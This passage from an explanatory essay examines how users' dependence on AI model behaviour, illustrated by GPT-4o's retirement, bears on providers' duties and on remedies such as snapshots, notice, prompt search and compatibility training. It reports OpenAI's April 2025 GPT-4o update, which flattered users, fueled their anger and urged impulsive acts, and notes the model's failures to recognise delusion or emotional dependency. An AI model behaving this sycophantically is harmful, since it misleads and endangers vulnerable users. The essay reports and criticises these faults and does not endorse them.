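Platformer distinguished between users who had lost a working routine and users who felt the loss personally. Willison quoted a person who used GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay, and who found GPT-5 different enough to interfere with that work. By contrast, a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. Other companies' models have inspired similar feelings, and on 2 August 2025 about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3.

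Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. The evidence here is individual posts and clinicians' general comments, which show that some people were strongly attached to the model but not how many.

Wright developed the law from cases in which programs broke and engineers could repair them by editing code. A person's working routine can't be repaired that way, but it otherwise fits the law well. Wright wrote that "somebody" would depend on a system's observable behavior and didn't specify that they had to do so through a program. GPT-4o's conversational style was observable, OpenAI hadn't guaranteed it, and people had built their work around it.

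Personal attachment is harder to classify, but the test may be whether a perfect imitation would satisfy the user. If it would, the user depends on the model's behavior, and the law applies. But someone who wants GPT-4o itself, and would reject a replacement that behaved identically, cares about something other than observable behavior. Both attitudes seem to exist. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that before the February retirement, some users were training their own versions using GPT-4o through the API, while others were begging Altman to keep the original.

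Google's chapter on deprecation also mentions emotional attachment, but treats it as a separate obstacle from Hyrum's law. Engineers were attached to the old systems they had built, and some objected to a removal by saying "I like this code!" Google addressed this partly by keeping deleted code searchable, but ChatGPT users had no equivalent.

Some of what users valued in GPT-4o was close to what OpenAI considered its faults. The company had already reversed one update for being too flattering. Just before the GPT-5 release, it acknowledged in a post that Willison quoted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Keeping the model unchanged would have preserved those failures too, much as bug-for-bug compatibility preserves bugs in ordinary software. But emotional dependence on GPT-4o may have harmed some people while the model was still available,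 whereas relying on the order of a hash table does no harm until the order changes.

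## Should users' dependence limit what providers change?

If people depend on behavior that a provider never promised, it is tempting to conclude that the provider shouldn't change it. The argument has four steps:

1. Users rely on behavior that the provider never promised.
2. Changing that behavior harms some of them.
3. The provider can foresee this harm.
4. The provider therefore owes its users stability, or at least notice.

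Hyrum's law supports the claim about reliance, but it supports the claim about foresight only in a general way. A provider with millions of users can be fairly sure that an update will break something for somebody, without knowing what or for whom. The evidence of harm is thinner, because studies of model updates mostly measured changes in answers rather than any resulting harm to people.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A café owner who closes down can foresee that the regulars will be worse off, but most people would say the owner owes them notice, not continued service. The argument needs a further premise about responsibility, for example that a company that knowingly lets people build on its product must take reasonable care before changing it. Hyrum's law doesn't establish this premise, because someone could accept the law completely and still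 think that users who rely on unpromised behavior do so at their own risk.

The law also makes a strict duty of stability hard to defend. If every observable behavior has someone depending on it, a provider that must never disturb anyone can't change anything, even to fix a fault that hurts other users. A duty to give notice is more modest, since a provider can announce a change and still make it.

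### Consent and cost

Providers can reply that their customers agreed to use models that change. OpenAI warns developers that software using its models may need occasional updates to keep working. In its *Changelog* for November 2026, OpenAI says it will regularly update the snapshot behind chat-latest, an alias for a current ChatGPT model, and recommends other models for production use. A developer who builds a product on chat-latest anyway has little reason to complain when the answers change.

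That reply is weaker when customers have no stable alternative, as is true of most people who use a model through a chat app. Customers also can't learn from a general warning what to check or when, and they can accept that a model will change but still expect to be told when it does. Sometimes the terms favor the customer. Developers who got less notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots than OpenAI's policy seemed to promise can cite the policy without having to argue that they depended on the models.

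Old models also cost money to run. According to Google's chapter on deprecation, running two systems for the same job gets more expensive over time, and the old one holds back the new one, which has to stay compatible with it.

This is a good reason not to run every model forever, but a weaker reason not to give a few more months of notice. Retirement also creates work for customers, who have to test and rewrite their programs. Even inside Google, teams that have to migrate without help see the work as an "unfunded mandate". A model provider can't do the work for outside customers, but it can help. OpenAI provides instructions that its coding agent, Codex, can use to move a project to the recommended model. It also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

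### When the behavior is harmful

The strongest case against preserving a model's behavior is that some of it is bad for the people who like it. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

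OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind. It edited the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

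A rule that protected whatever users enjoyed might have protected the April update too. VentureBeat reported that one critic similarly saw the campaign to save GPT-4o from retirement as evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted losing it. The April update was much easier to withdraw, though, because it had been fully available for only a few days and people had had little time to build anything around it.

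The episode better supports a duty to notify users of changes. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later promised to announce even seemingly subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain known limitations. An announcement wouldn't have made the model less flattering, but it would have told users why ChatGPT was suddenly praising them so much.

OpenAI also came close to supplying the missing premise about responsibility. It wrote that because so many people depended on one system for guidance, "we have a responsibility to adjust accordingly". But it meant paying more attention to how the model affects people, which may require changing something they rely on. Dependence can therefore be a reason to change a model as well as to leave it alone. The provider usually decides which reason applies, and it may find it convenient to call an expensive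 old model harmful. If it publishes its reasons, outsiders can at least judge them.

### Could dependence make behavior too hard to change?

Tillman (2026), in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an article for the research organization Forethought, has the opposite worry, that the behavior companies choose for their models now may carry over into much more capable models, for which it could be a poor fit. Tillman thinks this may happen even though companies treat their model specs, the documents that set out how their models should behave, as provisional. OpenAI's spec, for example, looks no more than three months ahead.

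The article gives several reasons for this. New models learn partly from text that older models wrote, companies find it hard to reopen rules that many departments have agreed on, and the public comes to expect certain behavior. Users and developers also get used to how models behave, which is the reason closest to Hyrum's law.

Tillman's example is refusals. Most models refuse to help with blatantly harmful acts, so developers take this for granted and don't build their own filters. If they switched to a model that didn't refuse, they might have to add some. Tillman calls such expectations "implicit API standards" and compares them to HTTP codes, the numbers that web servers send back to report things like a missing page. So much software relies on those codes that changing them would be extremely difficult. The phrase is very close to Wright's "implicit interface", but Tillman doesn't mention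 Hyrum's law. Refusals are less accidental than hash order, because companies choose them and publish rules about them.

Tillman acknowledges that this kind of inertia applies only to uses that already exist. The most important uses of AI may not have started yet, so nobody can depend on how a model behaves in them. The article cites GPT-4o as a model that was hard to drop, but it is mixed evidence, because users' protests brought it back and OpenAI still removed it from ChatGPT about six months later. A habit shared by every company's models could be harder to change than one model's style.

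Some resistance to change may be useful. If people expect models to be politically impartial, they are more likely to notice and object when a government or company demands a biased one.

Tillman recommends preparing for changes before anyone needs them. A company could draft alternative specs, build the training data and tests for a different behavior, try it on internal models, and then release it to a limited group of public users. One behavior that might need to change is corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to accept human control and correction. Tillman thinks companies may someday want less of it, but concedes that this is disputed.

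The article also advises companies to look for "wet cement" moments, when a new use is appearing and its conventions aren't yet settled. One example is how an AI agent working for one person should treat the other people it deals with. Go's developers acted on a similar idea when they shuffled hash order, although they wanted to prevent expectations from forming at all.

### Comparing the remedies

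Providers and users can reduce the damage without settling who is responsible for it. The remedies protect different things:

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshots | Most behavior, until shutdown | Changes to the systems around the model |
| Longer notice | Time to test and switch | Customers who miss or ignore the notice |
| Planned outages | A chance to find forgotten uses early | Differences in how the replacement behaves |
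| Users' own tests | Behavior that somebody thought to test | Everything else |
| Automated prompt search | The ability to change models | Requirements that nobody measured |
| Training for compatibility | Many of the old model's answers | Open-ended conversation |
| Open weights | The model itself | Customers who need a host to run it |

Like Facchini's GPT-4.1 experiment, an experiment in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) suggests that a snapshot can change. It used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents. The effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update. That is plausible, but such a uniform zero could also mean that something else in the experiment had stopped working.

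Faults in a provider's own systems are a clearer example. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Anthropic had misrouted up to 16% of requests, and some answers contained stray characters. Requesting a specific model version doesn't protect a customer from errors like these.

Most of the developers in Kim's study of retirements switched late despite being notified, and Google's experience may explain why. Its engineers found that warnings discourage new uses of an old system but rarely persuade existing users to leave, and that people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. A warning works better when it arrives when the reader can act on it. OpenAI now lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, so customers' software can warn them even if nobody reads the email.

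Google's teams announce temporary outages before removing a system, which lets other teams discover that they depend on it and then prepare or ask for a later date. Similar outages would help the developers in Kim's study who learned of a shutdown from an error message. But a model provider would be interrupting outside businesses, and some of their programs would hide the errors from users. An outage also shows only that a program needs the old model to be available. A provider could test whether the program needs the old model's particular behavior by announcing a short trial in which the replacement answers the requests.

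Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write their own contract for a model, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that fails. A company that generates code might require a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, perfect formatting and no security violations. The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable, while tasks with structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

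Three to five runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model fails a task 10% of the time, it has about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of passing five runs in a row. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the number of runs, the passing thresholds or the prompts. Prompts are the hardest to choose under Hyrum's law, because users often don't know what they rely on. Blocking an update also requires access to the old version, which a silent update removes. Testing tools can be discontinued too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool.

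*The Problem is Prompt Debt* (Breunig, 2026) argues that users create some of their dependence themselves. Whenever a model makes a mistake, developers add an instruction to the prompt that suits that particular model. Eventually the prompt becomes hard to understand and fails in new ways on any other model, so developers stay with the one they have and hope the provider won't retire it as its deprecation emails say. The term "prompt debt" was already in use in April 2026, when *The Prompt Debt Spiral* (2026) described the same cycle.

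Breunig cites a report from Datadog, a software monitoring company, which found in March 2026 that GPT-4o, then almost two years old, was the most-used model in the traffic it observed. That fits the argument, although some customers may have been happy with the model. In Kim's study, most developers who switched models just replaced the model's name, but developers with the worst prompts may not have switched at all.

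Breunig's remedy is to use measurements to define what the application should do, and then have software search for a prompt that scores well. When a provider retires a model, the developer runs the search again on its replacement. Breunig says that evaluating a new model then takes hours instead of weeks, but reports no timings. If switching models is that easy, providers could reasonably expect more of their business customers, but not of someone who misses GPT-4o's conversational style.

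**Training for compatibility.** A provider can also train a new model to stay close to the old one. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did this for models adapted to a single task with an adapter, a small trained add-on. They started with the new model's adapter and trained it further, moving its predictions toward the new model's where it predicted the next piece of text correctly and toward the old model's where it did not.

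For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips on a language-understanding test from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In one such update, the method lowered accuracy on school mathematics by three percentage points and barely reduced negative flips. It also requires both models to divide text into the same units, and it may pass on the old model's biases. Echterhoff and colleagues even saw value in a mild form of what programmers call bug-for-bug compatibility, in which the new model repeats the old one's mistakes when it has no better answer, since users may have learned to work around them.

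Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, take up a related problem. A provider may want to change how a model answers medical questions, say, and leave everything else alone. Under their method, the developer declares the intended scope before training. Afterwards, every decision that has changed outside that scope counts as leakage. A limit on total change wouldn't work, because:

total change = m × (change inside the scope) + (1 − m) × (leakage)

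Here m is the share of requests inside the scope. In one update, m was 8.9% and the model changed 23.7% of its decisions on those requests. Those changes alone came to 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would have rejected the update even with no leakage.

In tests on mostly multiple-choice questions from eleven domains, only 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by narrow updates fell inside the declared scope. One medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9% of decisions there. When Usama and Qadir also trained the new models to match the old model's decisions on a range of unlabeled questions, leakage (changes outside the declared scope) from several kinds of update fell to between a third and a seventh of its former level. They could then certify statistically that it was below 5%. On one of the two main models,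 this extra training lost part of a small medical improvement.

This would let a provider give much more useful notice, by stating what it meant to change and showing that little else had changed. But the method failed on open-ended chat, the kind of output that GPT-4o's most attached users relied on. Just grouping requests differently on the computer changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, and with that much variation the method could not certify any update.

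*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a simpler release rule. A provider would release a new model only if tests showed that it did not perform worse than the old one by more than a set amount on any predefined group of cases, and would otherwise keep the old one. Like Sheng and Lu's method of sending risky questions back to the old model, this works only while the old model is still available.

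**Open weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and keep a copy. This protects only people who run the copy themselves. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models among those the data company planned to stop hosting, and warns that requests naming them would fail. Customers who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model unchanged on another computer for as long as they liked, but they would have to pay for the hardware and decide for themselves when a fault had become too harmful to keep.
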